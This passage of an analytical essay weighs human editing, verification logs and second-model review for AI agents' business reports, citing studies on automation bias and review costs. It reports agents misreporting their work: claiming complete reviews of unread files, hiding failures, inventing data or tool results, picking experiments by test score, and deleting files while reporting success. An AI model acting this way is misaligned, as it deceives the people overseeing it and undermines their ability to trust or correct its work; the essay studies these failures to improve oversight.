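*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), a study of programmers, shows in more detail how a reviewer can work on a document and still miss its error. The study began with interviews of 12 regular users of AI. Several said they checked less when they were in a hurry or when the tool had been doing well. One described accepting its output without much thought until it cited an article that didn't exist, which "snapped me out of it".

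The researchers then gave 36 people six short programming tasks each. A coding agent wrote the code, and the participant decided when it was ready to hand over. The code was correct in two tasks. In two others it had a visible failure, meaning that it failed an automatic check and a comment explained the problem. In the remaining two it had a silent error, meaning that it passed the check but broke one of the written requirements. Participants knew that the check covered only basic functions.

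Participants readily noticed the visible failures but fixed only 28 of the 71 silent errors for which the researchers had a result (39%). After 79% of the misses, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their average confidence was almost as high when they missed an error as when they fixed one (4.12 versus 4.30 in the first round of three tasks). A company therefore can't rely on editors' confidence to tell which memos are safe to send.

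Few of the misses happened because participants did no extra checking. In 65 of the 71 cases, they did some checking beyond the compulsory test, but in 23 of those, that meant rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work. Participants looked at a risk specific to the task in 40 cases and produced evidence that could expose the error in 35. In five of those 35, they didn't realise what the evidence meant. They recognised the error in the other 30 and fixed it in 26. The remaining two fixes came from people who hadn't run a targeted test.

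In one task, the agent had to add up a member's charges but ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the example or testing cancelled charges wouldn't reveal the error, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. Similarly, an editor of the sales memo can add up the regional figures and reread the paragraph on the north without asking whether "sales" means orders or invoices.

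Reviewers who fixed the error spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task, compared with 5.8 for those who missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone into making the repair, so the difference doesn't prove that slower reading finds more errors. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent errors, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference, so a company's heaviest agent users won't necessarily be its best reviewers.

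Participants saw their results after three tasks, and the share of silent errors they fixed rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second. They were no more likely to do extra checks, but their checks were better targeted. Some had also begun to suspect a trap, which an editor whose last six memos looked fine would not. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent errors that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Those 11 cases came from only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

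The catch rate for reports could be higher or lower than the rate for code. Programmers can run code, and the participants had a full written list of requirements. The CFO's editor can't run a memo, and nobody may have written down what the CFO means by "sales". But a finance manager who has edited the memo for years knows the business, while these participants were 25 years old on average and new to the tasks, some of which they considered unimportant. The catch rate also varied widely with the kind of error, with participants fixing 8% of the silent errors in one task and 75% in another. The similarity between 39% here and 41% in the experiment by Wiles and colleagues is therefore mostly a coincidence. A company that wants to know its own catch rate has to plant errors in its own reports.

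### Automation bias and the loss of skill

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer system's suggestion even when it is wrong. It makes reviewing a draft different from writing one, because an editor who reads "northern sales fell because a distributor postponed an order" starts with an answer and has to find a reason to doubt it. In a related effect called anchoring, people are more likely to agree with a system's decision if they see it before forming their own.

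Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue from these effects that "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent produces more material than a person can follow, so the person relies on shortcuts, such as treating fluent writing or citations as signs of accuracy. Frequent requests for approval also lead people to stop paying close attention to what they approve. Because they no longer do the work themselves, they gradually lose the skill needed to judge it. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this in 1983 as an irony of automation. The more a system can do, the less practice its operator gets, but the operator still has to step in when something unusual goes wrong.

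Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. If developers train agents on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, the agents may learn to write reports that discourage close reading. An agent writing the memo might then confidently explain every regional change and leave out the query that failed.

Some steps of this argument have stronger evidence than others. *Looks Fine to Me* supports the claim that people rely on weak signs of success, since participants were confident in code that had only passed a basic test. The drop from 12 of 24 to 1 of 11 also fits the idea that one good result is enough to make a reviewer relax. Mitchell and colleagues present the feedback loop as a possibility and report no experiment showing that it has happened.

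The claim about lost skill is plausible but has less direct support. If heavy use of AI quickly made people worse reviewers, frequent users should catch fewer errors. They didn't in *Looks Fine to Me*, and in the experiment by Wiles and colleagues, managers who used AI every day scored about the same as everyone else. Neither comparison rules out skill loss, because frequent users may have been better reviewers to begin with, and skills may take years to fade. A finance manager who compiled the memo by hand for a decade will remember that orders and invoices have different dates. The larger risk may be that the manager's successor, who has only read the agent's drafts, never learns this.

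Mitchell and colleagues address the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes many steps that the user has to follow and authorise. But *Looks Fine to Me* gives the objection some support, since participants who had seen their results checked better in the second round. An editor of monthly memos rarely gets such feedback, because people can't report errors they haven't noticed.

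Better agents may make review harder in another way. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who argue that companies will find it harder and more expensive to motivate people to oversee AI as it becomes more reliable. At a 2% error rate per claim, the memo's editor has an average of 0.8 errors to find each month. At 0.1%, there would be one error in every 25 memos on average, and an editor could read carefully for two years and find nothing.

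These are reasons to change how people review, as Mitchell and colleagues recommend, but someone could also use them to argue for dropping it. If the editor has stopped paying attention, the company is paying for a check it isn't getting, and the CFO may trust the memo more because someone supposedly checked it.

### The time that review takes

The most practical argument for unedited delivery is that review takes time, and its share of the total time grows as agents get faster. An agent might write the memo in ten minutes, but if the finance manager needs an hour to check it and can't start until the afternoon, the CFO waits half a day. A company with 200 such reports a week would need several people to review them full time.

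*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) uses GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional tasks, to show how human review limits the time AI saves. OpenAI announced that leading models could do the tasks roughly 100 times faster than experts. If an expert reviews every output, GPT-5 makes the work at most 3.6 times faster, even if every output is perfect. When experts also redo the work that fails, it is only 1.12 to 1.39 times faster. GPT-5 is now an old model, but a newer one can't get past the limit set by review time unless people review faster or review less.

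Lijo also works out how much checking is worth doing. Suppose a draft contains an error with probability *q*, and that a reviewer who looks for an error that is there takes *κ* minutes on average to find it. The chance of finding it within *V* minutes is then 1 − e^(−*V*/*κ*). An error costs *R* minutes to repair if the reviewer finds it and *c* minutes to sort out later if not, so each find saves *c* − *R* minutes. The first minutes of checking are the most productive, and the reviewer should stop when another minute of checking saves less than a minute of later work. This happens at

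*V* = *κ* ln(*q*(*c* − *R*)/*κ*).

If *q* is below *κ*/(*c* − *R*), checking isn't worth starting. In Lijo's example, finding an error takes 5 minutes (*κ*), repairing it takes 10 (*R*) and sorting it out later takes 600 (*c*), so the threshold is 5/590, or about 0.85%.

With the same costs and a 55% chance that the CFO's memo contains an error, the best checking time is about 21 minutes. If errors take 20 minutes to find, the best time rises to about 56 minutes. But if a wrong figure would take the company less than about 19 minutes to sort out, the best choice is not to check. Unedited delivery may therefore be right for a weekly chart that people only glance at. These figures are rough, partly because the model assumes that each draft has at most one important error and that anyone who looks for long enough will find it. In practice, an editor can't find an error by rereading the draft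 if the evidence is in a customer's email that they can't open.

As long as checking is still worthwhile, a better agent shortens the checking but doesn't improve the finished report, because the reviewer stops when the remaining risk falls to a threshold that depends only on the costs. Making errors easier to find, for example by linking each figure to its source, does make the report more accurate.

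One weakness of the time argument is that skipping review may only move the work to the reader. In *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (2026), 187 respondents (18.9%) described colleagues sending them AI output that they then had to verify, shorten or redo. One objected to receiving AI documents with a request to check them for accuracy, because "it's as if they're subcontracting the work to ME!" If the CFO spends 30 minutes working out why the northern figure looks odd, the company has used an executive's time to save an editor's.

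The second is that a company can't know an agent is good enough to go unchecked until people have checked a lot of its work. Lijo calculates that reviewers would have to check 352 drafts of the same kind and find no errors to show with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.85% of drafts are defective. That would take more than 29 years for a monthly memo and about a year for a daily one. Testing the agent on past months, where the right answers are known, would be faster.

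In Lijo's example, underestimating the agent's error rate wastes more time than overestimating it. A reviewer who believes the agent errs a tenth as often as it does saves about 12 minutes of working time per draft, but the company loses about 33 minutes once it has dealt with the extra errors. Overestimating the error rate by the same factor wastes about seven minutes.

Companies can also shorten the review itself. If four queries supply all of the memo's company figures, and figures from the same query tend to be right or wrong together, an editor can check one figure from each query. Adding the other 12 claims makes 16 checks instead of 40. At two minutes each, they would take about half an hour, which is an acceptable delay for a monthly memo to a CFO but not for 200 reports a week.

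### Bad news on its way up

The second argument for unedited delivery is that people who edit reports may have reasons to change them for the worse. A sales director editing the memo could change "we lost our largest customer" to "we are managing some changes in the customer base". The director may think the new wording is fairer, or may want to solve the problem before the CFO hears about it. If a regional manager has already softened the sentence, the CFO could receive a memo that contains no false statement and still miss its most important fact. An agent has no bonus that depends on northern sales and doesn't have to face an angry CFO, so it lacks these reasons to soften the news.

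Softening by editors is a serious concern, and catch rates don't measure it, because an editor who softens bad news hasn't missed an error. But it is doubtful that an agent will pass on bad news faithfully. Mitchell and colleagues cite research on "agentic upward deception", in which agents hid failures by giving unsupported results, substituting other sources for unavailable ones, or making up files. OpenAI's latest models also sometimes leave known obstacles out of their reports. An agent may have no personal interest in northern sales, but its training may have rewarded reports that make its work look successful.

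No experiment seems to have compared how much bad news reaches executives through edited and unedited agent reports. Without one, the concern that editors soften bad news mainly affects who should edit. A finance manager who doesn't answer for sales has less reason to soften the memo than the sales director does. The company could also keep the agent's original draft so the CFO can see what the editor changed.

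### When the reviewer is worse than the agent

The third argument is that a human editor can make a good report worse. If the agent is right more often than the editor, some of the editor's corrections will replace correct statements with wrong ones.

The best-known evidence is a meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024) pools 370 results from 106 experiments, mostly with AI that predates today's language models. It compares results across different tasks using Hedges' *g*, the gap between two groups in standard deviations. People working with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than the better of the two working alone (*g* = −0.23).

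As *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises the result, people and AI together did better than either alone when the person was better than the AI (*g* = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54). *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) gives an example in which the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people with AI 69%. The people in that example were bad at deciding when to trust the AI over their own judgment. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the losses appeared in decision tasks, while content-creation tasks showed gains. It also notes that the studies from 2022 and 2023, taken alone, showed no overall effect, which left open whether the problem would disappear with newer AI.

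Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the 2024 analysis in October for generative AI, using 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53). In the 171 results that also measured AI alone, the combination did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (*g* = −0.35, 95% confidence interval −0.52 to −0.18). AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so some of the figures may be wrong. It is reassuring that the result closely matches the 2024 one, which came from almost entirely different studies.

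*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) found something similar for predictions about new businesses. The best human expert's forecasts combined with the best model's were no more accurate than the model's alone. But the researchers combined the forecasts afterwards, so nobody could check the model's reasoning for mistakes.

An editor who catches 60% of the errors in the sales memo removes 0.48 errors per memo on average. The memo also has about 39 correct claims. If the editor wrongly changes more than 1.2% of those, or about one claim in every two memos, the edited version will contain more errors than the draft. That is a reasonable concern, because almost a third of the flags in the experiment by Wiles and colleagues were mistaken. False alarms should make up an even larger share of flags when real errors are rare.

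A flag does no harm until someone acts on it. An editor who doubts a revenue figure can look it up in the invoicing system, and will rarely replace a correct number with a wrong one after checking. The danger comes from edits based on a hunch, such as changing the reason given for a fall in sales because another sounds more likely. Requiring editors to have a source for every factual change would remove most of that danger.

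The meta-analyses also compare people and AI on whole tasks, while an editor and an agent can each do a different part. Vaccaro and colleagues found better results when people and AI divided the work, although they warn that this comparison can't prove that the division caused the improvement. The agent is probably better at computing 28 growth rates without error, so an editor adds least by recalculating percentages. The editor is better placed to know about last spring's discount or the customer who is leaving, and the result for cases where the person is stronger applies to that part of the work.

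### The executive as the reviewer

If the CFO will read the memo anyway, the company could treat that reading as the review. The CFO knows the business better than most editors, can tell immediately that "sales" should mean invoices, and may already have heard about the customer who is leaving. The CFO also gets the news before anyone has softened it. Evan Ratliff was in the same position when he recognised that his AI technology officer's progress report was false.

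Most executives would find a report harder to check than an editor would. To find the double-counted orders, the CFO would have to open the sales database, which may require access they don't have or a query they don't know how to write. The agent's execution trace might show the error, but the CFO is even less likely than an editor to read it. The CFO can then only judge whether the memo seems plausible, and a northern figure of $4.6 million instead of $4.1 million probably would.

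The experiment by Wiles and colleagues gives some idea of how well senior people review in a hurry. Of the managers who signed up, 20% were executives and another 46% were directors or vice presidents. Participants had about four minutes per document and knew that their job was to find mistakes, but those who thought they were checking an AI tool's work missed 59% of the mistakes. A CFO who reads the memo to decide whether to cut the northern budget isn't looking for mistakes. If such a reader caught 20% of the errors, the chance of acting on a flawed memo would fall only from 55% to 48%.

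An editor who doubts a figure can hold the memo until someone has checked it, but a CFO who reads the memo at 8.55 for a meeting at nine can only ignore the figure or use it. Executives can review reports properly if they have time set aside, access to the sources, and someone to ask before they decide. This is realistic for a founder with one important report a week, but not for a CFO who gets 20.

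The CFO can protect the board by checking the memo before forwarding it, but then the CFO has become its editor. If the CFO forwards it unread, its first readers are the board members, who know less about northern sales than anyone else who could have checked it.

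## Can a verification log replace human review?

A company that can't spare an editor could send an agent's memo to the CFO with a verification log that lists the claims a person or program checked, the source for each check and the result. The CFO could then open the log instead of asking a colleague whether a figure is right. How useful the log is depends on who or what wrote it, which checks it covers and whether anybody reads it.

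### What a good entry holds

The table shows a sound entry for one claim in the sales memo.

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | The northern region's invoiced revenue for November was $4.1 million. |
| Source and version | Invoicing system, as it stood at 06:00 on 3 December |
| Query or calculation | Sum of northern invoices dated 1 to 30 November, minus refunds, with a link to the stored query |
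| Type of check | Recalculation from a separate source, the general ledger |
| Result | Match, with $4.1 million in both |
| Checked by | A script that the finance team wrote (no person looked at the result) |
| Time | 06:14 on 3 December |
| Unresolved items | Customers dispute two invoices worth $9,000 in total. |

Some of these fields look bureaucratic, but a missing one can hide a mistake. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, describe an agent that released a software fix and reported the new version "deployed and healthy". The health check was real, but its result was for an older version. A sales agent would make the same mistake if it checked Thursday's memo against Tuesday's copy of the database.

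The result field should hold what the check returned, not the agent's opinion of it. In another case, an agent ran a program that looks for faults in code, kept only the line "Checked 236 files in 144ms. No fixes applied." and reported "All clean". The line showed only that the check had run, and a later check found a fault. *Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* (2026) therefore proposes that anyone tracing a number in a manuscript should see the value in the evidence and the value in the claim, along with the pass or fail result.

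The field for unresolved items is the easiest to leave empty. One agent tested a plug-in's startup using a stand-in for the real program, then assured the user that the plug-in would start normally. It hung on the next attempt. Yang and colleagues suggest that the agent should have said the test succeeded but that it had not yet checked startup in the real program. They haven't tested whether this wording helps readers make better decisions.

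### The agent's account and the system's trace

An agent can write a verification log the same way it writes the memo, by composing plausible text about what it did. The system records an execution trace as the work happens, so the trace doesn't depend on the agent's account. A CFO may not be able to tell whether a log comes from a trace or from the agent's account.

In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) compared agents' own accounts with their traces. They gave 12 models sets of files to review, for example to turn a software team's backlog into a planning brief, and asked each agent to say which files it had covered. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file completely unread, although all the files would have fitted into the model's working memory. In 52.8% of those incomplete runs, the agent explicitly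 claimed to have covered everything, and in another 27.5% it did not mention the gap. The counting was generous, since a single line unique to a file was enough for the file to count as read.

The researchers had planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of them, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file. Agents that admitted to gaps in their review missed even more (77%), but their readers could see that the review was incomplete.

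The researchers designed the tasks to be demanding, three of the five were about code, and newer models have since replaced several of those tested. But more capable models in the Claude and GPT families were no more honest about incomplete reviews than less capable ones. Yang and colleagues found a similar problem in ordinary work, where 37% of 435 reports by coding agents contained at least one false or unsupported claim about the work. The closing note in the sales memo, where the agent says it matched every regional total to the invoices, is also a claim by an agent about its own work, and copying it into a log forty times would not make it more reliable.

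A better log is built from the agent's trace. *LEDGER* (2026) separates the layer that captures an agent's steps from a review layer that arranges them around claims, so a reviewer can follow a reported result back to its evidence. In the sales memo, a program could fill in the query, source, time and result from the trace, and the agent would supply only the claim.

This would expose a model that makes up a tool's answer instead of using the tool, which sometimes happens according to *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI systems that do research. The trace then contains no call to the tool, so the program has nothing to put in the entry. The survey also warns that a trace omits anything done outside the system that records it, such as a manual change to a spreadsheet. The company must keep its logs where the agent cannot alter them. *Can AI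 autonomously build, operate, and use the entire data stack?* (2025) recommends storage that makes any tampering evident.

### Four entries for the sales memo

Even a log built from a complete and accurate trace can mislead. The table shows what such a log might contain for four facts that matter to the CFO.

| Claim in the memo | Check and result in the log | The facts |
|---|---|---|
| Northern invoiced revenue was $4.1 million. | Recalculated from the general ledger: match | The claim is right. |
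| A competitor cut its prices by 8%. | Opened the cited article and found the competitor's name: pass | The article says that the competitor is considering a cut. |
| Sales were $12.3 million. | Recalculated from the orders table: match | The total is right for orders, but the CFO means invoices. |
| None | None | The largest customer has given notice, and the memo doesn't mention it. |

The price-cut entry accurately records a weak check. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) lists five conditions that current systems often confuse: whether a citation is present, whether the source is relevant, whether it supports the claim, whether anything contradicts the claim, and whether the report leaves evidence out. Finding the competitor's name in the article tests only the first two. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) proposes storing an excerpt of the article with its address and retrieval time,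 and separately measuring whether the source implies the claim. With the excerpt in the log, the CFO could see within seconds that the price cut hadn't happened. GPTZero had to compare claims with their sources in this way to find the unsupported ones in KPMG's report.

The entry for $12.3 million is harder to fault, because its source and arithmetic are both correct. *NumTrace* (2026), a method for auditing the numbers in financial analyst agents' reports, would record what the report presents the figure as, including its concept, period, unit and scope, and what the number at the source represents. Here the two descriptions would be "sales" and "orders placed". They would help a reader who knows that the CFO counts sales by invoices. Until somebody wrote down that "sales" means invoices, though, they would not help a program, and the log would confirm the wrong number every month.

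The departing customer has no entry because the log covers only claims that the memo makes. A company could add a statement about completeness, but it would have to be specific. According to *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026), a claim about an agent can be audited only if it specifies the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records needed and who supplies them, and the rule for deciding. The auditor can then call the claim supported only with evidence that the records captured every relevant action. Without that evidence, the claim is undecidable, and the auditor names the missing record.

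The claim "The memo reports every notice of termination from the 20 largest customers in November" could meet this standard if the company collects all such notices in one place. There is no rule for deciding what is important, so the claim "The memo leaves out nothing important" could not meet the standard.

### A clean-up in which every check passed

A blogger called Rajiv describes a real omission of this kind in *What My Checks Missed After an AI Agent Deleted 474 Files*. He asked an agent to tidy a folder of notes. It moved his bookmarks into a single table of 723 rows, deleted 474 files and wrote a thorough report explaining why.

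Rajiv counted the deletions himself instead of relying on the report. He also opened four of the files the agent had kept and compared about eight rows of the table with the original notes. Everything he checked matched. Later that night, a separately written program showed that the agent had extracted only the first web address from each note. Ninety notes had more than one, so the table was missing 196 of the 919 addresses, or about 21%.

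The eight rows came from notes with only one address, which the faulty method handled correctly. But Rajiv could have compared all 723 rows with their sources and still found no mistake, because a missing address has no row to check. He concludes that checking for completeness requires starting from the original notes and tracing where each item went.

He also built a small exercise that shows why counting isn't enough. In one faulty version, the converter puts the wrong address in a row, but the number of rows and distinct addresses stays the same. The checker finds the error because it has a list of the right answers, written in advance and independently of the converter.

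For the sales memo, the equivalent check would be to look up the status of the 20 largest customers and test whether the memo reports every important change. That would catch the customer who has given notice, but only because somebody thought of checking customers beforehand. If the next important fact is a regulator's letter or a warehouse fire, the memo could omit it and still pass. Important facts are also harder to count than web addresses, which anyone can recognise.

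Separate logs can also miss work that spans several agents' tasks. The same night, Rajiv had eight agents each convert a different collection of files. All eight reported success, but none had reconciled the shared tracking document with all the results.

### What a passed check establishes

If the system captured the trace properly, a log entry shows that a specific check ran on a specific claim, which source it used, and what the result was. For the northern revenue figure, that is nearly everything an editor would want to know. As the price-cut entry illustrates, a log entry doesn't show that the check was the right one, nor does it show that the memo is complete.

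A verification log also doesn't establish that a conclusion follows from the claims. Suppose a memo recommends cutting the northern budget because sales there are lower than a year ago. The log could confirm both years' figures, and the recommendation could still be wrong because a discount last spring made the earlier figure unusually high.

A log can also show many successful checks that remove little of the risk. In the earlier example, the error rate was 0.5% for the 28 company figures, 8% for the seven explanations and 2% for the five claims from the web, which gave a 56% chance of at least one error. If automatic checks found and corrected every wrong company figure, the log could show 28 of 40 claims, or 70%, as verified. The chance of an error in the other 12 would still be 1 − (0.92^7 × 0.98^5), or about 50%. If a person instead checked only the seven explanations and corrected every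 mistake in them, the chance of at least one error in the report would fall to 1 − (0.995^28 × 0.98^5), or about 21%.

Those error rates are invented, but the pattern is plausible because a program can check figures much more easily than reasons. A log can therefore replace much of an editor's arithmetic, and it can at least provide some evidence for checking the explanations. If the distributor's postponed order was worth $60,000 and northern sales fell by $500,000, an entry with both numbers would show that the order can't explain the fall, although someone would still have to think of comparing them.

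### Finding faults with and without the records

Raw execution traces contain more information than a verification log, and an experiment has measured how much they help. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) examined Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two systems that plan machine-learning experiments, run them and write papers about the results. Shah presented the study at the World Conferences on Research Integrity in May 2026 (Library Learning Space, 2026).

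The researchers invented a task, sorting sequences of coloured shapes by a hidden rule, so that the models couldn't have seen it in training. They then looked for four problems:

- choosing easy datasets to make a method look good
- using test data during training
- picking flattering measures of success
- trying many methods and reporting only the one with the best test result

To find out whether the systems peeked at the test data, the researchers made 20% or 30% of the test answers wrong. A method that didn't peek could then score only about 80% or 70%. Neither system peeked, but The AI Scientist v2 reported a perfect score in three of 20 runs. It had sometimes used part of the data or created its own, and its papers didn't always disclose this. Agent Laboratory did each of these things once in 20 runs and disclosed neither. Its logs recorded faster training or prototyping as the reason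 for inventing data. Library Learning Space accurately describes the systems as "making up data", but the paper doesn't show that either system intended to deceive.

Both systems also favoured experiments with good test results. The researchers gave each system sets of five finished experiments and reversed the test scores, so that the experiment with the best training and validation results had the worst test result. The AI Scientist v2 chose that experiment 82% of the time before the switch and 31.5% of the time afterwards, while Agent Laboratory went from 78.5% to 43.5%. The AI Scientist v2 also began choosing the experiment with the worst training and validation results 49% of the time, which it had never done before the switch. Researchers are supposed to keep test data for a single final measurement, because selecting the winner by its test score makes the result look better than it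 is. A sales agent would do something similar if it calculated growth in five ways and showed the CFO only the most striking percentage, even if that percentage was correct.

The evidence on the other two problems was weaker. Agent Laboratory mostly picked the first four datasets on the list, while The AI Scientist v2 tended to pick easy datasets when it could see earlier methods' scores. The researchers found no deliberate misuse of measures.

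They then tested whether a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, could detect the four problems as an auditor. For each problem, they assembled 200 projects, half of which had it. When a problem was rare or absent, they inserted it by hand, and for test data leaking into training, they changed both the code and the logs to match.

| | Paper alone | Paper, logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 51.4% | 74.0% |
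| Problems detected | 47.0% | 78.3% |
| False alarms on sound projects | 44.3% | 30.0% |

With only the paper, the auditor did about as well as a coin toss. The records helped a lot, especially with selective reporting, where detection rose from 32% to 67%. This is good evidence for keeping them, and Luo and colleagues recommend that journals require logs and code with AI-generated papers. Of 24 research systems that Ding and colleagues examined, 83% had released code, but only 38% had released the traces or the random seeds needed to repeat a run.

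Even with the records, the auditor missed more than a fifth of the problems and raised many false alarms. If only one project in ten had a given problem, instead of half, about 78% of the auditor's flags would be wrong. A newer model might do better. The experiment supplied logs and code together, so it can't show how much the logs alone contributed, and no auditor can use logs to find a fault that left no sign in them.

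The auditor had the complete history, including the experiments that the systems didn't report. A short log for an executive might list only the checks behind the final figures and leave out the four other growth calculations. The CFO would then be in nearly the same position as an auditor who had only the paper.

### People reading traces

Boredom does not affect how a program reads a long trace. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how well people read such traces. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company who had some experience with agents. The agent, Magentic-UI, performs tasks in a web browser and shows its steps in text and screenshots.

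In the opening study, participants used the agent for three tasks and could correct it as it worked. They still got a wrong result in 1 of 9 completed attempts to order a pizza, 5 of 10 attempts to collect recipes and 10 of 12 attempts to compare ticket prices at an aquarium. In the pizza error, the log was false. It showed that the agent had added three items to the basket, and the participant believed it, but the basket contained two. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent estimated a child's ticket price because it couldn't find the real one. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the right answer.

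The researchers then tried three shorter displays of finished work. A flowchart showed the agent's steps, a written summary linked its statements to screenshots, and a checklist showed the requirements the answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made. Participants recognized 39% of the wrong answers as wrong with the flowchart, 52% with the linked summary and 65% with the checklist. Each display came with different tasks, which may explain part of the difference.

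People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process seemed reasonable. This is a particular danger with a verification log, because a list of sensible steps, such as opening the database, adding up the regions and comparing them with last year, can reassure a reader even if one of the steps went wrong.

For the final study, the researchers combined the checklist with the full trace. Each requirement had a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross, and readers could click through to the evidence. Every participant judged four answers with the old display and four with the new one. Half of the answers were wrong.

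| | Old display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Average time when participants caught a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when they missed one (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

Each display had 48 judgements, so the gain in accuracy amounts to two more correct judgements. The study was too small to rule out a useful improvement. The time saving is also uncertain because its confidence interval includes zero. The rise in confidence among people who were wrong is worrying, though its size is very uncertain. After seeing a column of green ticks, a CFO who would otherwise have half-trusted the memo may not phone anyone about the northern figure.

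The researchers made the ticks by hand from the agent's own account, so the new display showed a green tick even if the trace wrongly stated that the agent had met a requirement. A log based on independent checks might do better, but it would still have trouble with omissions. One participant could check individual facts but said of the agent's claim that its search was complete, "I can't really check that".

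### What an approval record leaves out

A log can also record that a person approved the memo. But Ding and colleagues point out that an accept or reject decision alone is no evidence that the reviewer could tell good work from bad, so the entry looks the same whether the reviewer checked the memo carefully or approved it without checking.

A year of entries tells the company a little more. If each claim has a 2% chance of being wrong, an editor with the 41% catch rate from the experiment by Wiles and colleagues would find something to correct in about 28% of memos. The chance of finding nothing in 12 memos would be 0.72^12, or about 2%. If the log shows 12 approvals and no corrections, either the agent is much better than assumed or the editor isn't checking carefully. The log doesn't show which, so the company can't use it alone to decide whether it still needs an editor.

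*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends collecting more evidence about approvals, including how long they take, how often reviewers edit or reject something, and the quality of a sample of their reviews. It also proposes giving reviewers some proposals that contain serious errors and blocking these before they can take effect. Only this planted-error test directly measures whether reviewers notice mistakes. A two-minute approval shows that nobody checked 40 claims against their sources, but a longer time doesn't prove that someone did, because the manager may have left the memo open without reading it.

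### The case for keeping logs

These weaknesses are a reason not to replace an editor with a log, but they matter much less if the editor has the log too.

A log can speed up review by making errors quicker to find. In Lijo's model, with the same costs as before, cutting the time to find an error from 20 minutes to five would also reduce the risk that remains when further checking stops being worthwhile, from 3.4% to 0.85%. A fourfold improvement may be optimistic, since the new display in the study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues saved only about 15%. But their participants, who had to judge web searches, had a harder job than an editor who can click on a revenue figure to see its query and its match in the general ledger.

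Logs also let a company check a sample of claims or reports when it can't check them all. Rajiv's case shows that the sample has to include source records as well as finished claims.

The value of verification logs is clearest after something has gone wrong. Rajiv recovered the 196 addresses because his version-control system had kept the deleted files. If the CFO discovers in March that the agent has been counting some northern orders twice, the log can show which query caused the error, when it began and which other memos used the same query. Without the log, someone would have to recalculate every figure the agent has produced.

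Najwa Aaraj (2026), who runs the Technology Innovation Institute, argues that companies need independent evidence of what their agents do, because they can't have a person check every action and still get the productivity they wanted. She says existing logs are often "partial, scattered or impossible to validate on their own". She proposes combining secure hardware with cryptographic records to prove which version of an agent ran, which data it used and whether it obtained the required approvals. This would be valuable for an agent that makes payments. For the sales memo, it could prove that the approved agent read the approved orders table, but not that orders were what the CFO wanted to see.

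Someone also has to suspect a problem before anyone investigates. A second program alerted Rajiv the same night, before he had permanently lost anything. If nobody at the company runs a second check on the sales memo, the CFO may cut the northern budget long before anyone has a reason to open the trace.

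## Can a second AI model do the reviewing?

If nobody has time to edit the sales memo, a second AI model could review it before the CFO reads it. Many companies surveyed for Snowflake's report expect to rely mainly on this kind of check. In tests, the best AI reviewers catch about 70% of planted errors, but they tend to miss the same errors as other models, including the one that wrote the memo.

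### How the review works

The simplest arrangement is to tell the agent, after it drafts the memo, to reread the draft and its query results and correct any mistakes. This needs no second system, but an agent that took "sales" to mean orders will probably read its own figure the same way again. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026), models reviewed the same research papers three times and found no additional errors in the repeat reviews.

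Kvochko compares using a separate writer and editor to a newsroom. The agent writes a draft and sends it to a second model, along with the CFO's request and the data. This editor returns either a corrected memo or a list of problems. If it returns a list, the agent revises the draft and sends it back, until the editor lists no more problems or the software reaches a limit on rounds. Someone has to decide beforehand what happens if problems remain when the limit is reached.

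In claim-by-claim checking, software splits the memo into its 40 claims and finds a source for each, and a model compares each claim with its source. In *DeepResearchEval* (2026), a system for grading research reports, the checker must answer Right, Wrong or Unknown, supply evidence from a source, and concentrate on the core claims instead of verifying every sentence. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) uses a stricter rule, under which a claim fails if the source doesn't mention it or leaves it uncertain.

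*DEER* (2025) notes that citation checkers usually skip uncited sentences, and it adds a step that looks for those sentences' sources elsewhere in the report. In the sales memo, perhaps only the five claims from the web would have citations, so these checkers would usually skip the rest.

In a panel, several models review the memo without seeing each other's answers, and a program combines their verdicts. If one objection is enough to hold the memo, the panel catches the most errors, but a false alarm from any model also holds it. A majority vote produces fewer false alarms but lets through any error that only one model flags.

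### Checks by code and judgements by a model

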